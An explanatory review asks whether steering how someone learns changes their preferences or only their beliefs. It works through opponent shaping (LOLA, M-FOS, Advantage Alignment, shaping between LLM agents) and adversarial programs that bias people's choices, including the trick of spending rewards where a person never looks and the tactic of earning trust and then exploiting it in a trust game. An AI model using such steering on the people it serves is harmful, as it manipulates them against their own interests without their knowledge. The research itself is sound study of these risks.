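# Whether steering how a person learns changes their preferences or only their beliefs and behavior

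## What can change when a person learns

People learn what to choose largely by trying things and seeing how they turn out. Anyone who controls what a person can try, such as a parent, a shopkeeper or the operator of a recommendation system, can therefore steer what that person later chooses. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied this kind of steering and can describe fairly well how it changes behavior. It is less clear whether it also changes what the person wants, or only what they believe and do.

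Suppose Ruth starts a job at an office where an automated assistant delivers drinks to the desks. On her first two mornings it brings her tea, and both times the milk is off. On the third morning it lets her choose, and she chooses coffee. A year later she still chooses coffee, and a colleague says that she now prefers it. Ruth has never had tea with fresh milk at the office, but if she did, she would enjoy it more than the coffee. Is the colleague right?

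### The parts of a learner

Computer scientists describe a learner like Ruth as a loop, and an outsider could interfere with the loop in several places. Ruth carries a *value estimate* for each drink, written q, which is her current belief about how rewarding it will be. Her *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns her situation into an order, and the adjustable numbers that define it are the *policy parameters*, φ. The order leads to an outcome o, the actual cup on the desk. How much she in fact enjoys that cup depends on her *reward function*, θ, which gives a value to every outcome, including those she has never tried and has no opinion about. Her *learning rule*, L, turns the experience into a new estimate. One morning then goes like this:

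- She orders: a = π_φ(q)
- She drinks what arrives and gets some enjoyment from it: r = θ(o)
- She revises her estimate: q_new = L(q, a, r)

A medicine that ruins the taste of tea changes θ. A rumor about the milk can change q before Ruth drinks any tea. If she starts copying whatever the person at the next desk orders, φ has changed, and if exhaustion makes her take in less from each cup, L has changed. The assistant in the story changed none of these directly. It intervened after Ruth ordered and before she got her cup, and her own learning rule, working normally, then changed q.

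### Basic and derived preferences

The colleague's remark can be read in two ways, which we can describe using rational choice theory, the standard economic account of decision. In that theory, an agent has beliefs and preferences, and acts to satisfy the preferences given the beliefs. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, distinguish an agent's "fundamental" preferences (here called "basic") over fully specified outcomes from "derived" preferences over actions, which the agent may revise after learning more about where the actions lead. A derived preference follows from basic preferences together with beliefs about what an option will lead to, while a basic preference does not depend on such beliefs.

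Ruth's basic preferences are about cups. Say she gets 0.8 from a good tea, 0.6 from a good coffee and 0 from a spoiled tea. Her derived preferences are about orders, and they depend on what she thinks each order will bring. If she is sure the coffee will be good, ordering tea is worth it only if she expects at least three teas in four to be good, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. After two mornings of sour milk, she no longer expects that. "She now prefers coffee" is therefore true only of her orders. If she could taste a good tea and a good coffee before choosing, she would still choose the tea.

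Two shopping examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrate the same distinction. A woman buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities. When she stops believing this, she loses her preference for the toothpaste but still wants healthy teeth as much as before. Another shopper's preference for a favorite mustard doesn't depend on a further goal like that, and it changes when the shopper grows tired of the mustard and starts to like another brand better.

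A basic preference and θ are closely related but can differ. θ covers drinks Ruth has never tried, and it is disputed whether she already has a liking for such a drink to discover or forms one when she tries it.

### Four ways to end up with coffee

The numbers show how little the final choice gives away. Ruth is new, so both of her estimates start at 0.5. After each cup she moves her estimate for that drink halfway toward what she got:

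q ← q + 0.5(r − q)

The 0.5 in front of the bracket is her *learning rate*. The first spoiled tea (r = 0) lowers her estimate for tea from 0.5 to 0.25, and the second lowers it to 0.125. Her estimate for coffee stays at 0.5 because she hasn't tasted any. If her policy is to order the drink with the higher estimate, she orders coffee. She would have ordered coffee after the first spoiled tea if she had been given the choice, but the second tea came without her ordering it.

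Her taste for good tea never changes, but left alone, she will not discover her mistake. Good coffees raise her coffee estimate toward 0.6, while her tea estimate stays at 0.125 because she no longer drinks tea. Two good teas would correct the mistake by raising her tea estimate to 0.46 and then to 0.63, which is higher than her coffee estimate can ever get.

Now change the learning rate. The assistant serves one spoiled tea and then one good one. At a rate of 0.5 the tea estimate falls to 0.25 and recovers to 0.525, and Ruth orders tea. Suppose a run of bad nights has cut her learning rate to 0.1. The same two cups take tea to 0.45 and then 0.485, and she orders coffee. (The tired Ruth is not obviously the one in error. The two cups average 0.4, and at the higher rate the most recent cup counts for a great deal.)

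The taste of tea can also change for her. Both cups are well made and the learning rate is again 0.5, but a course of medicine has made tea taste of metal, so each cup now gives her only 0.2. Her estimate falls to 0.35 and then to 0.275, and she orders coffee. This time, drinking more tea will not bring her back to it, because her estimate is approaching the true value. In this case the colleague is right on both readings.

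The policy can also lead Ruth to order coffee. She has two good teas, which raise her estimate for tea to 0.725, and her tastes stay the same, but she orders coffee because she copies the person at the next desk.

| Version | Teas served | What the influence changed | Tea estimate after two cups | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled milk | two spoiled | the evidence, and through it q | 0.125 | coffee |
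| Tiredness | one spoiled, one good | the learning rule L | 0.485 | coffee |
| Medicine | two good | the reward function θ | 0.275 | coffee |
| Copying | two good | the policy parameters φ | 0.725 | coffee |

Real people don't always choose the option with the higher estimate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the model of choice that machine-learning researchers use most often, called Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person chooses the best-looking option more reliably. If Ruth's estimates are 0.125 for tea and 0.5 for coffee, she orders coffee about 98 percent of the time when β = 10, but only 59 percent when β = 1. An outsider who lowered her β would make her drink a good deal more tea without changing what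 she likes or what she expects. But β also affects how often she tries tea again, so changing it changes how she learns.

### Whether tastes change at all

The medicine version assumes that a basic preference can change, which some economists have resisted. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977, in a paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, that stable preferences can explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing, with only information (more precisely, prices and income) changing. One general way to defend such a view is to describe the outcomes more finely. For example, "good tea" can be split into tea that tastes of metal and tea that doesn't. On this description, Ruth always disliked the taste of metal and has only learned that tea now comes with it, so the medicine changed only her beliefs.

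Dietrich and List doubt that every change of preference can be explained as the arrival of information. If it could, Ruth must have given metallic tea some probability beforehand, and could not have been unaware of it. Learning also rules possibilities out and does not normally bring them back, so it is hard to explain a person whose preferences switch back and forth with the setting. Similarly, a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he predicts that he will want the wine once inside. This precaution makes sense if he expects his preferences to shift, but little sense if he expects only to be better informed. One can still treat preferences as stable by assuming that people have beliefs about, and rankings of, a huge number of finely distinguished outcomes, but Dietrich and List find that psychologically implausible, and it loses the simplicity that made the theory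 attractive.

These objections count against the claim that *every* change is informational, but they do not show that any particular change is non-informational. Whether Ruth's taste changed depends partly on how precisely one describes a cup of tea, so anyone who reports a changed taste should say what they count as an outcome.

Dietrich and List also propose an account in which preferences can change without new information. An agent ranks alternatives by their "motivationally salient" properties, the ones the agent focuses on in forming the preference. Given a set M of salient properties, the agent weakly prefers x to y exactly when x's properties in M rank at least as high as y's, according to a *weighing relation* over combinations of properties. The weighing relation stays fixed while M varies.

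Their example uses cakes, which may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. Suppose the agent ranks sweet and healthy cakes first, then those that are only healthy, then those that are only sweet, then those that are neither. When both properties are salient, the agent prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet cake that isn't healthy. When only sweetness is salient, the agent prefers the sweet one. Somebody can therefore reverse the agent's choice by getting it to stop thinking about health, without telling it anything about the cakes.

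The ranking of cakes changed, but whether a basic preference changed depends on which preference one treats as fundamental. Dietrich and List point out that one can also choose the weighing relation, which is held over cakes *as the agent perceives them*, and that relation did not change. They leave it to psychology to decide between the two descriptions. A workable convention for sorting cases is to put the change under θ if the shift of attention alters how much the person enjoys eating the cake, and under φ if it alters only which cake the person points at.

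### Steering the evidence and altering the rule

The spoiled-milk and tiredness versions could both be called "shaping" someone's learning, but they differ in whether they steer the evidence or alter the learning rule. A learning rule is a function that turns experience into new estimates. *Steering the evidence* means choosing which experiences go into the function. *Altering the rule* means replacing the function, for instance by changing how fast the person updates or how much they explore.

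A mistaken estimate takes longer to correct if the person's learning rate has also fallen. If spoiled milk has misled Ruth about tea but her learning rate is still 0.5, she needs two good teas before her estimate for tea passes the highest value coffee can reach. If her learning rate has also fallen to 0.1, she needs twelve, and she will be just as slow to correct her estimate of everything else in the canteen.

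People use "shaping a learning rule" both for influencing what a learner learns under a fixed rule and for changing the rule itself. Most of the literature does the first. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), each agent "shapes the anticipated learning of the other agents" by choosing its own behavior for its effect on how their policies will be updated. This is called opponent shaping, and it leaves the other agents' payoffs and update formulas unchanged. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) also leaves the learning rule unchanged, though it uses the phrase "influencing the dynamics of human learning". In its model, a person who is still finding out what they like asks for an option, and a robot decides which option to carry out. The robot's choice determines what the person experiences next, but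 the person's strategy for turning past results into the next request is the same with the robot as without it.

Both models assume fixed payoffs, so we can't use either to find out whether steering the evidence changes a real person's tastes. There is some reason to think it can. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews psychological research in which people who had made a choice often came to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. Later work found that this happens mostly when the initial preference is weak or uncertain, as it is for someone still learning what they like. A year of ordering coffee might leave Ruth fonder of coffee. The assistant, which only ever touched the milk, would then have changed her θ through her own choices.

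### A warning about θ

The same Greek letter stands for quite different things in the papers behind these models.

For Foerster and colleagues, θ is an agent's policy parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. Their simplest learner adjusts these parameters directly, in small steps in the direction that raises its own expected return, and keeps no separate value estimates in the sense of q. For Chan and colleagues, θ describes how rewarding each option is, which the person does not know at the start and learns by trying the options. This is close to a taste, but it is tied to a particular option, such as "tea from this kitchen", so it depends on both what the drinker likes and how reliable the milk is.

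Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use θ for a person's whole cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what happens. They define the person's reward function, informally, as whatever the best available technique for learning rewards would output if applied to the person now. Existing techniques do not separate what a person wants from what they believe or from a lack of skill, so they may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. By this definition, two spoiled teas can be enough to change Ruth's reward function. Carroll and colleagues say it "seems strange" to describe a mere change of belief that way, but they keep the broad definition because they doubt that anyone can fully separate the parts of θ in practice.

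| Source | What its θ stands for | Symbol from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | policy parameters | φ |
| Chan and colleagues | how rewarding each option is | θ, with the option's reliability held fixed |
| Carroll and colleagues | the whole cognitive state | no single symbol; θ, q, φ and L separately |

From here on, θ means only what a person would enjoy or value in each outcome, whether or not they know it yet.

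## Opponent shaping: steering a learner whose payoffs stay fixed

Unlike the assistant that served Ruth spoiled tea, which steered her by accident, an opponent shaper steers on purpose. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate another player's learning dynamics and the behavior that follows. This definition does not include what the other player wants. Both players' payoffs are explicit formulas in these models, so one can check exactly what the steering changes.

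### One step of foresight

Suppose the canteen cook decides each day how much trouble to take over the soup, φ₁, and Ruth decides how much soup to order, φ₂. Soup is worth more to her the more trouble the cook takes. The cook likes large orders and dislikes trouble. Their payoffs are:

- Ruth: V₂ = φ₁φ₂
- The cook: V₁ = φ₂ − φ₁²/2

Ruth is a *naive learner*: she improves her own payoff step by step and treats the cook's behavior as fixed. Each day she changes her order by Δφ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂φ₂, where η is the step size. Here the slope ∂V₂/∂φ₂ is φ₁, so with η = 0.1 she adds 0.1φ₁ to her order.

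A cook who ignores Ruth's learning takes φ₂ as given, so trouble only lowers the cook's payoff, and the cook sets φ₁ = 0. A shaper instead maximizes the payoff after Ruth's next learning step, V₁(φ₁, φ₂ + η∇V₂). This equals φ₂ + 0.1φ₁ − φ₁²/2, which is highest at φ₁ = 0.1. If Ruth was ordering one bowl, she now orders 1.01, and the cook's payoff is 0.005 higher than with no trouble.

This is the idea behind LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, the method with which Foerster and colleagues began this line of work. In most games the payoff after the learner's step is too complicated to maximize directly, so they approximate it:

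V₁(φ₁, φ₂ + Δφ₂) ≈ V₁(φ₁, φ₂) + (Δφ₂)ᵀ ∇_φ₂V₁(φ₁, φ₂)

The first term is what the shaper would get if the learner stood still. The second multiplies the learner's movement by what each unit of that movement is worth to the shaper. Substituting the naive step for Δφ₂ and differentiating with respect to φ₁ gives the LOLA update, with δ as the shaper's own step size:

Δφ₁ = δ ∇_φ₁V₁ + δη (∇_φ₂V₁)ᵀ ∇_φ₁∇_φ₂V₂

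An ordinary learner would use only the part before the plus sign. In the part after it, ∇_φ₂V₁ is the rate at which the shaper's payoff changes with the learner's policy (1 for the cook, who gains one unit per bowl). The mixed derivative ∇_φ₁∇_φ₂V₂ measures how much the shaper's policy changes the gradient the learner follows, and is also 1 here. With η = 0.1, the whole correction is 0.1, so the cook stops at φ₁ = 0.1, where the marginal loss from taking more trouble has also risen to 0.1.

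The full derivative has one more term, because φ₁ can also affect how much the shaper gains from a given movement. Foerster and colleagues drop this term. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) keeps it as part of a fix for LOLA, which can fail when each agent pushes ahead because it assumes the other will give way. For the cook, the extra term is zero because an ordered bowl is worth the same however the soup was made.

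Shaping changes Ruth's policy parameter φ₂, but her payoff formula remains V₂ = φ₁φ₂. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes shaping as a force that "alters the opponent's loss landscape" (a loss is a payoff with the sign reversed). The landscape Ruth faces on a given day is the slice of V₂ at the cook's current φ₁, which is flat at φ₁ = 0 and slopes upward as φ₂ increases at φ₁ = 0.1. The cook can choose the slice by setting φ₁ but can't change V₂, so altering the landscape doesn't change what Ruth is after.

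So Ruth has gained a derived preference for larger orders, while her basic preferences about soup haven't changed. The soup really is better, so her new preference isn't based on a mistake, unlike her low opinion of the office tea.

The steering works through the learner's own payoff, V₂. If V₂ were constant, the learner would be indifferent between outcomes, the mixed derivative would be zero, and the correction would vanish from the update.

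Foerster and colleagues tested the method on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who both cooperate get −1 each and two who both defect get −2 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Two naive learners ended up defecting and averaged about −1.99 each per round. When a naive learner faced a LOLA agent, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both gained, as the cook and Ruth both did. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, the policy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, and got close to −1 each.

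### Steering over many rounds

LOLA looks one step ahead and needs a formula for how the other player learns. *COLA* (2022) points out that this formula assumes a naive learner, so it is wrong when the other player learns in any other way.

A cook who looks only one step ahead earns less than one who plans further. Suppose the cook plans for ten days and Ruth's order starts at one bowl. An improvement on the first day raises her order on all ten days, while an improvement on the last day raises it on only one. The best plan is to start at φ₁ = 1.0 and come down by 0.1 a day. Over the ten days, this earns the cook 1.925 more than taking no trouble, against 0.5 more for the one-step shaper, who sets φ₁ = 0.1 every day. Ruth's order also rises by 0.55 bowls instead of 0.1.

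Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, built a shaper that finds such plans by trial and error. Their method, M-FOS, adds an upper game in which each move is the choice of a policy for a whole episode of the original game, and the reward is that episode's total payoff. After each episode, the opponent learns in its usual way and the shaper chooses its next policy. After 100 episodes, the training algorithm adjusts how the shaper chooses policies, aiming for a higher total, and the process restarts with a new opponent. The shaper doesn't need access to the opponent's payoffs or learning algorithm, although in the small matrix games it does observe the opponent's current policy.

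In the prisoner's dilemma, this shaper averaged −0.51 against a naive learner. The learner averaged −2.14, which is worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Lu and colleagues found that the shaper played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then switched back and forth between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The learner's steps were too small for it to find the best reply before the shaper's policy changed again.

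This can be called exploitation because the learner's payoffs are fixed. Measured by V₂, the learner did worse than it would have done with the simplest policy available. If V₂ had changed along with the learner's behavior, there would be no obvious standard for saying that it had lost anything.

Whether shaping hurts a learner depends on the shaper's objective and the number of players, not on anything about the learner. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, M-FOS brought every opponent tested to full cooperation when its objective was the average reward of all players instead of its own. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) found that a single shaper exploited the others in every three-player game but had mixed success in games with four or five players.

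Later work made shaping cheaper to compute. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, assume that each player maximizes its own expected return and chooses by the Boltzmann rule from the previous section, with Q, the expected return from an action given how the other player currently behaves, as the expected utility. An *advantage*, A, is how much better an action is than the player's average in that situation. The shaper learns in the ordinary way, except that it replaces its own advantage at time t with:

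A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

A¹ is the shaper's advantage, A² is the opponent's, and γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to events that are further apart in time. The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for the shaper so far. Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.5 for the shaper and 1 for the opponent, and βγ is 0.5. If the sum is +2, the modified advantage is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, and training makes this generous action more likely. If the sum is −2, the modified advantage is −1.5, and training makes the action less likely. The shaper therefore learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment, much as in tit-for-tat, which is roughly the policy these agents learn in the prisoner's dilemma.

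Duque and colleagues explain that the shaper changes the opponent's Q-values, so the opponent, which still maximizes its return, has to change its behavior. The Q-values act as derived preferences, while the underlying rewards stay fixed. At β = 0, where the opponent chooses at random whatever its returns, the extra term disappears. As with the indifferent soup customer, a shaper cannot steer a player whose choices do not depend on its payoffs.

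*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) compares shaping with a change of objective in a simulation where companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate damage and investors decide which companies to fund. One intervention rewrote the investors' rewards to make them value a company's environmental score, at the top setting almost to the exclusion of profit. The other left the rewards alone and trained the agents with Advantage Alignment. In a version of the simulation adjusted so that selfish and collective interests conflicted, the Advantage Alignment agents reached the highest total wealth, with much less spending on mitigation than the agents with rewritten rewards. Both interventions changed how the agents invested, but only rewriting the rewards changed the investors' objectives.

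### Language models as learners

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether shaping works between language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and chose each move by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D". A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The learner saw the rules and the previous round's moves, and its weights were updated after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. Its weights were updated only at the end of the trial, so its training rewarded it for how the learner changed over five updates.

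After training, each pair played 100 more games. The average payoffs per round were:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperative shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

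In matching pennies, one player wins when the two moves match and the other wins when they differ, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In chicken, going straight beats a player who swerves but is disastrous if both do it. In the stag hunt, the best outcome requires both players to choose the stag, but most pairs of naive learners ended up choosing the hare. For the last row, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until it was the shaper's best outcome, and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. The learner's average payoff rose from 0.10 to 2.86 because its opponent had a different objective.

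The running count alone does not explain these results. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a summary of past play to one of two ordinary learners, and this was not enough for effective shaping. However, they used only one small model and reduced all communication to one-token moves.

It is less obvious what counts as a language model's preferences. In the first game, the trained learner kept cooperating for about 0.1 points a round, when defecting would have earned it at least 1. Someone who saw only its moves might conclude that it had come to like being generous. The payoff table, which is part of the training program, had not changed, but the model's weights, which produce its moves, had. If the model's preferences are the scores it was trained on, shaping did not change them. If they are the dispositions its weights now hold, shaping may have changed them, and the payoffs can't show whether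 it did. The same choice of definition arises for a person, but nobody has a person's payoff table.

### What the steerer has to know

The cook knew the learner's payoffs, V₂, but *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a steerer who knows only its own. The learner is "no-regret", meaning that its average payoff falls short of what the best single action would have earned in hindsight by an amount that shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. The steerer aims for the *Stackelberg value*, the most it could average by committing to one fixed mix of moves and letting the learner respond in its own best interest. Earlier work had shown that, under mild conditions, a steerer who knows the learner's payoffs can get as close to this value as it likes.

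A steerer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs, and knows only that the learner is no-regret, can fail. Zhang and colleagues construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the steerer uses, some no-regret learner will keep it below its target by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. A steerer that knew which game it was playing could reach the target in either.

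The steerer doesn't need to know the whole payoff table, though, only which action is best for the learner against each mix of the steerer's moves. That stays the same if all the learner's payoffs are multiplied by a positive number, or if the learner gets a bonus that depends only on the steerer's move. The steerer can sometimes discover the learner's best actions with only partial knowledge of the learning algorithm. Suppose the learner has two actions and always shifts toward the one that would have done better against the steerer's last mix. The steerer plays a mix, watches which way the learner shifts, and halves the range that could contain the switching point, the mix at which the learner's best action changes. Seven rounds of this locate the switching point to within 1/128 of the full range.

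The impossibility result is compatible with the success of M-FOS because it concerns a steerer that must work against every possible no-regret learner. M-FOS is given neither the learner's payoffs nor its algorithm, but it trains repeatedly against the same kind of learner with the same payoffs, so it picks up the missing information by trial and error.

In these results, the steerer works out what the learner prefers and then commits to a policy that exploits those preferences without changing them. If steering changed the learner's payoffs, the steerer's information would become outdated and the policy might stop working. But here too the payoffs are assumed to be fixed, so the theorem is no evidence about real people's preferences.

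### When the method itself speaks of preferences

One variant seems to contradict all this. Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, propose to shape "agents' preferences towards cooperation". Their agents minimize losses, L₁ and L₂, and each agent adds a share of the other's loss to its own:

- L₁′ = L₁ + c₁L₂
- L₂′ = L₂ + c₂L₁

The "preference parameter" c stands for goodwill. A positive c makes an agent cooperative and a negative c makes it hostile.

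Each agent's own algorithm updates the c in that agent's loss, and neither agent can set the other's c directly. The agents still have some influence on each other, because each estimates from past changes how the other's goodwill tends to change with its own, and uses this estimate when adjusting its own. An agent may therefore become friendlier partly because it predicts that the other will become friendlier in return.

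Whether this amounts to a changed preference depends on which loss measures what the agent wants. Qiao and colleagues judge the results by the original losses. In one of their examples, L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y, where each agent controls one of the two numbers. Selfish agents settle at x = y = 0.5, with a loss of 0 each. With c₁ = c₂ = 1, they settle at x = y = 0.25, with a loss of −0.25 each. Goodwill counts as a success because it lowers the values of L₁ and L₂, whose formulas stay fixed. On that reading, L₁ and L₂ play the role of θ, and c is part of the learning rule because it changes the direction in which the agent updates. If the modified losses were instead the agents' real aims, both agents would have come to want something new, but there would have to be another reason for calling the outcome an improvement.

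### From learners to people

Opponent shaping can partly model an AI system that steers people to suit itself, but the learner's preferences stay fixed throughout. In these models, a player with a better picture of how the other learns can gain lasting influence, and a patient player may build up cooperation first and exploit it later. The learner can end up worse off by its own standards even though no one has lied to it. All of this would be worrying in a system that deals with people.

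Opponent shaping also fits people less well than the word "opponent" suggests. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes experiments in which some human players responded to extortion by "disciplining", or hurting themselves to hurt the extortioner. They may have hoped to make the extortioner stop. They may also have minded the unfairness, in which case their θ included more than points in the game. Advantage Alignment is also hard to apply to people because its algorithm estimates the opponent's advantages from the opponent's actual rewards, which nobody can observe directly in a person. We would need experiments to learn how far an algorithm can steer real people without access to those rewards.

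To model a change of preference, we would have to add a θ that the shaper's actions can change, as Carroll and colleagues do in their models of changeable reward functions. In the soup example, let θ be Ruth's enjoyment of a bowl the cook took no trouble over, so that V₂ = (θ + φ₁)φ₂. So far θ has been 0. Now suppose good soup makes her slightly fonder of soup in general, so that θ grows by 0.05φ₁ each day.

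The cook now has a reason to change Ruth's taste, even though the cook's payoff formula does not include it. With two days to plan for, the best opening is φ₁ = 0.2 if θ is fixed and 0.205 if θ can move, because the first day's trouble makes Ruth somewhat fonder on the second. The difference is small, but it grows with the number of days ahead.

Suppose the cook sets φ₁ = 0.1 for ten days. Ruth's order rises from 1 bowl to 1.10 if θ is fixed, and to about 1.12 if θ moves. We can't tell which happened from her order on the tenth day, because she would reach the same figure with fixed tastes and slightly larger learning steps (η = 0.1225 instead of 0.1). We can tell once the cook stops taking trouble. If her tastes are fixed, her order stays where it is. If θ has risen to 0.05, her order keeps rising by 0.005 bowls a day, although the soup is no better than it was at the start.

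## Reward schedules that steer people's choices

Ruth's payoff for soup was a formula, so anyone could check that it hadn't changed. Real people have no such formula, but an experimenter can pay them for certain outcomes and control when the payments arrive. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a program that does this, which they call an adversary. It got people to favor one of two buttons even though both were assigned the same number of rewards.

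### Practicing on a stand-in

The opponent shaper M-FOS learns by playing the same kind of learner over and over. People are too slow for that, so Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a recurrent neural network to stand in for them. After each choice, the network uses the choice and its reward to update an internal state that summarizes past events, then gives a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network's weights until these probabilities fit what people did. For the two-button task, the data came from 484 people who had played without an adversary.

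The network is built on very few assumptions about how people learn, which matters because the usual assumptions can be wrong. In *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019), Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues had 101 people, about two thirds of them with depression or bipolar disorder, press two keys for snacks. The healthy participants were *less* likely to repeat a key just after it had earned them a snack. A rule like Ruth's predicts the opposite, since a reward raises her estimate for whatever produced it. The network learned this pattern from the data.

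The researchers then froze the network's weights and trained the adversary against it. On each trial, the adversary received the network's internal state, the trial number and a count of the rewards it had assigned so far, and decided which buttons would give a reward. It scored a point whenever the network chose the target button. After training, people made the choices instead of the network. The network still received each person's choices, which kept its internal state up to date for the adversary.

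### Rewards where nobody looks

Each person made a series of choices between two squares on a screen. A smiley face meant a one-cent reward, and a sad face meant no reward. People never learned whether the other square would have earned a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not reward only the target. The 157 people who played against it, all recruited online, chose the target on about 70 percent of trials.

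The adversary did this by using up the other button's rewards when the person was unlikely to press it. A reward on an unpressed button counts toward the 25, but the person never sees it. In simulations, the adversary began by assigning rewards to the target several times in a row. When the network's state indicated that the person had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other button, which Dezfouli and colleagues call "burning" them. Meanwhile, it rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep the person choosing it and saved rewards for later. If the person started pressing the other button, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while.

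People who like to alternate usually go back to the target on the trial after an unrewarded press of the other button. For these people, the adversary also put a reward on the other button on that trial.

Suppose someone presses the target on 70 of 100 trials and the other button on 30, and each button has rewards assigned to 25 of the trials. If the rewards were assigned at random, both buttons would seem to give a reward about a quarter of the time. But if 22 of the target's rewards fall on trials when the person presses the target, and only 3 of the other button's rewards fall on trials when the person presses that button, the target seems to give a reward 31 percent of the time and the other button 10 percent.

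The method needs a good model of the particular learner. The adversary trained on human data produced a bias of 76 percent in the human stand-in, but 55 percent in an artificial learner with a simple value-learning rule (Q-learning). The adversary trained on that artificial learner produced a bias of 74 percent in it and 58 percent in the human stand-in. Real people were a little harder to steer than their stand-in, perhaps because the people who supplied the training data differed from those tested.

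In another experiment, the adversary controlled when rare shapes appeared instead of controlling rewards. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common ones and hold back for the rare ones, which made up a tenth of the total. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. The adversary's order made the task harder, so a program can steer what people do without first changing their preferences or their beliefs about rewards.

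### Earning trust for profit or for fairness

The third experiment used a ten-round trust game. In each round a person, the investor, gets 20 units of money and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples what the investor sends, and the trustee returns any share of the total. Here the adversary played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Dezfouli and colleagues built the stand-in with data from 232 people whose trustee had repaid at random. These people generally invested more when they had got more back in the previous round.

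The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It made large repayments at first, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75 percent to encourage them. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

A second adversary, tested on 155 people, aimed to equalize the two players' total earnings. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, which leaves both with 20. If the investor sends fewer than 5, no repayment can make their earnings equal: an investor who sends 4 keeps 16, while the trustee has only 12. Like the profit-seeking adversary, the fair one therefore had to get people to invest more, and it made large repayments in the early rounds. It left a smaller gap between the players' earnings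 than either the profit-seeking adversary or the random trustee did.

Both adversaries steered people by building trust, but they used it differently. The profit-seeking one left people with a belief about their partner that was no longer true by the final round, while the fair one's later behavior mostly matched the belief it had given them.

### A contest in steering

The two-button task came from a competition that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) had announced the year before. The competition was meant to test whether mathematical models of learning steer people better than psychological rules of thumb do. A "choice architect" relies on rules of thumb, such as that first impressions count, while a "choice engineer" uses a model of the learner to find the schedule that should bias the learner most. Academic teams could enter either a fixed schedule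 for all 100 trials, chosen from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ permitted ones, or a program that responded to each person's choices during the task.

Before the contest, Dan and Loewenstein ran simulations to show how much successful steering depends on having the right model of the learner. Against a simulated Q-learner, an architect's schedule that put the target's rewards first and the other button's rewards last produced a bias of 55 percent. A fixed schedule optimized for that learner produced 64 percent, and a responsive program produced 70 percent. When they optimized the fixed schedule and the responsive program for a different model of learning, the biases dropped to 53 and 52 percent, hardly better than chance.

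The organizers then tested the entries on about 3,500 people. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule used a model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia, and Exploration) and beat schedules built on Q-learning or intuition.

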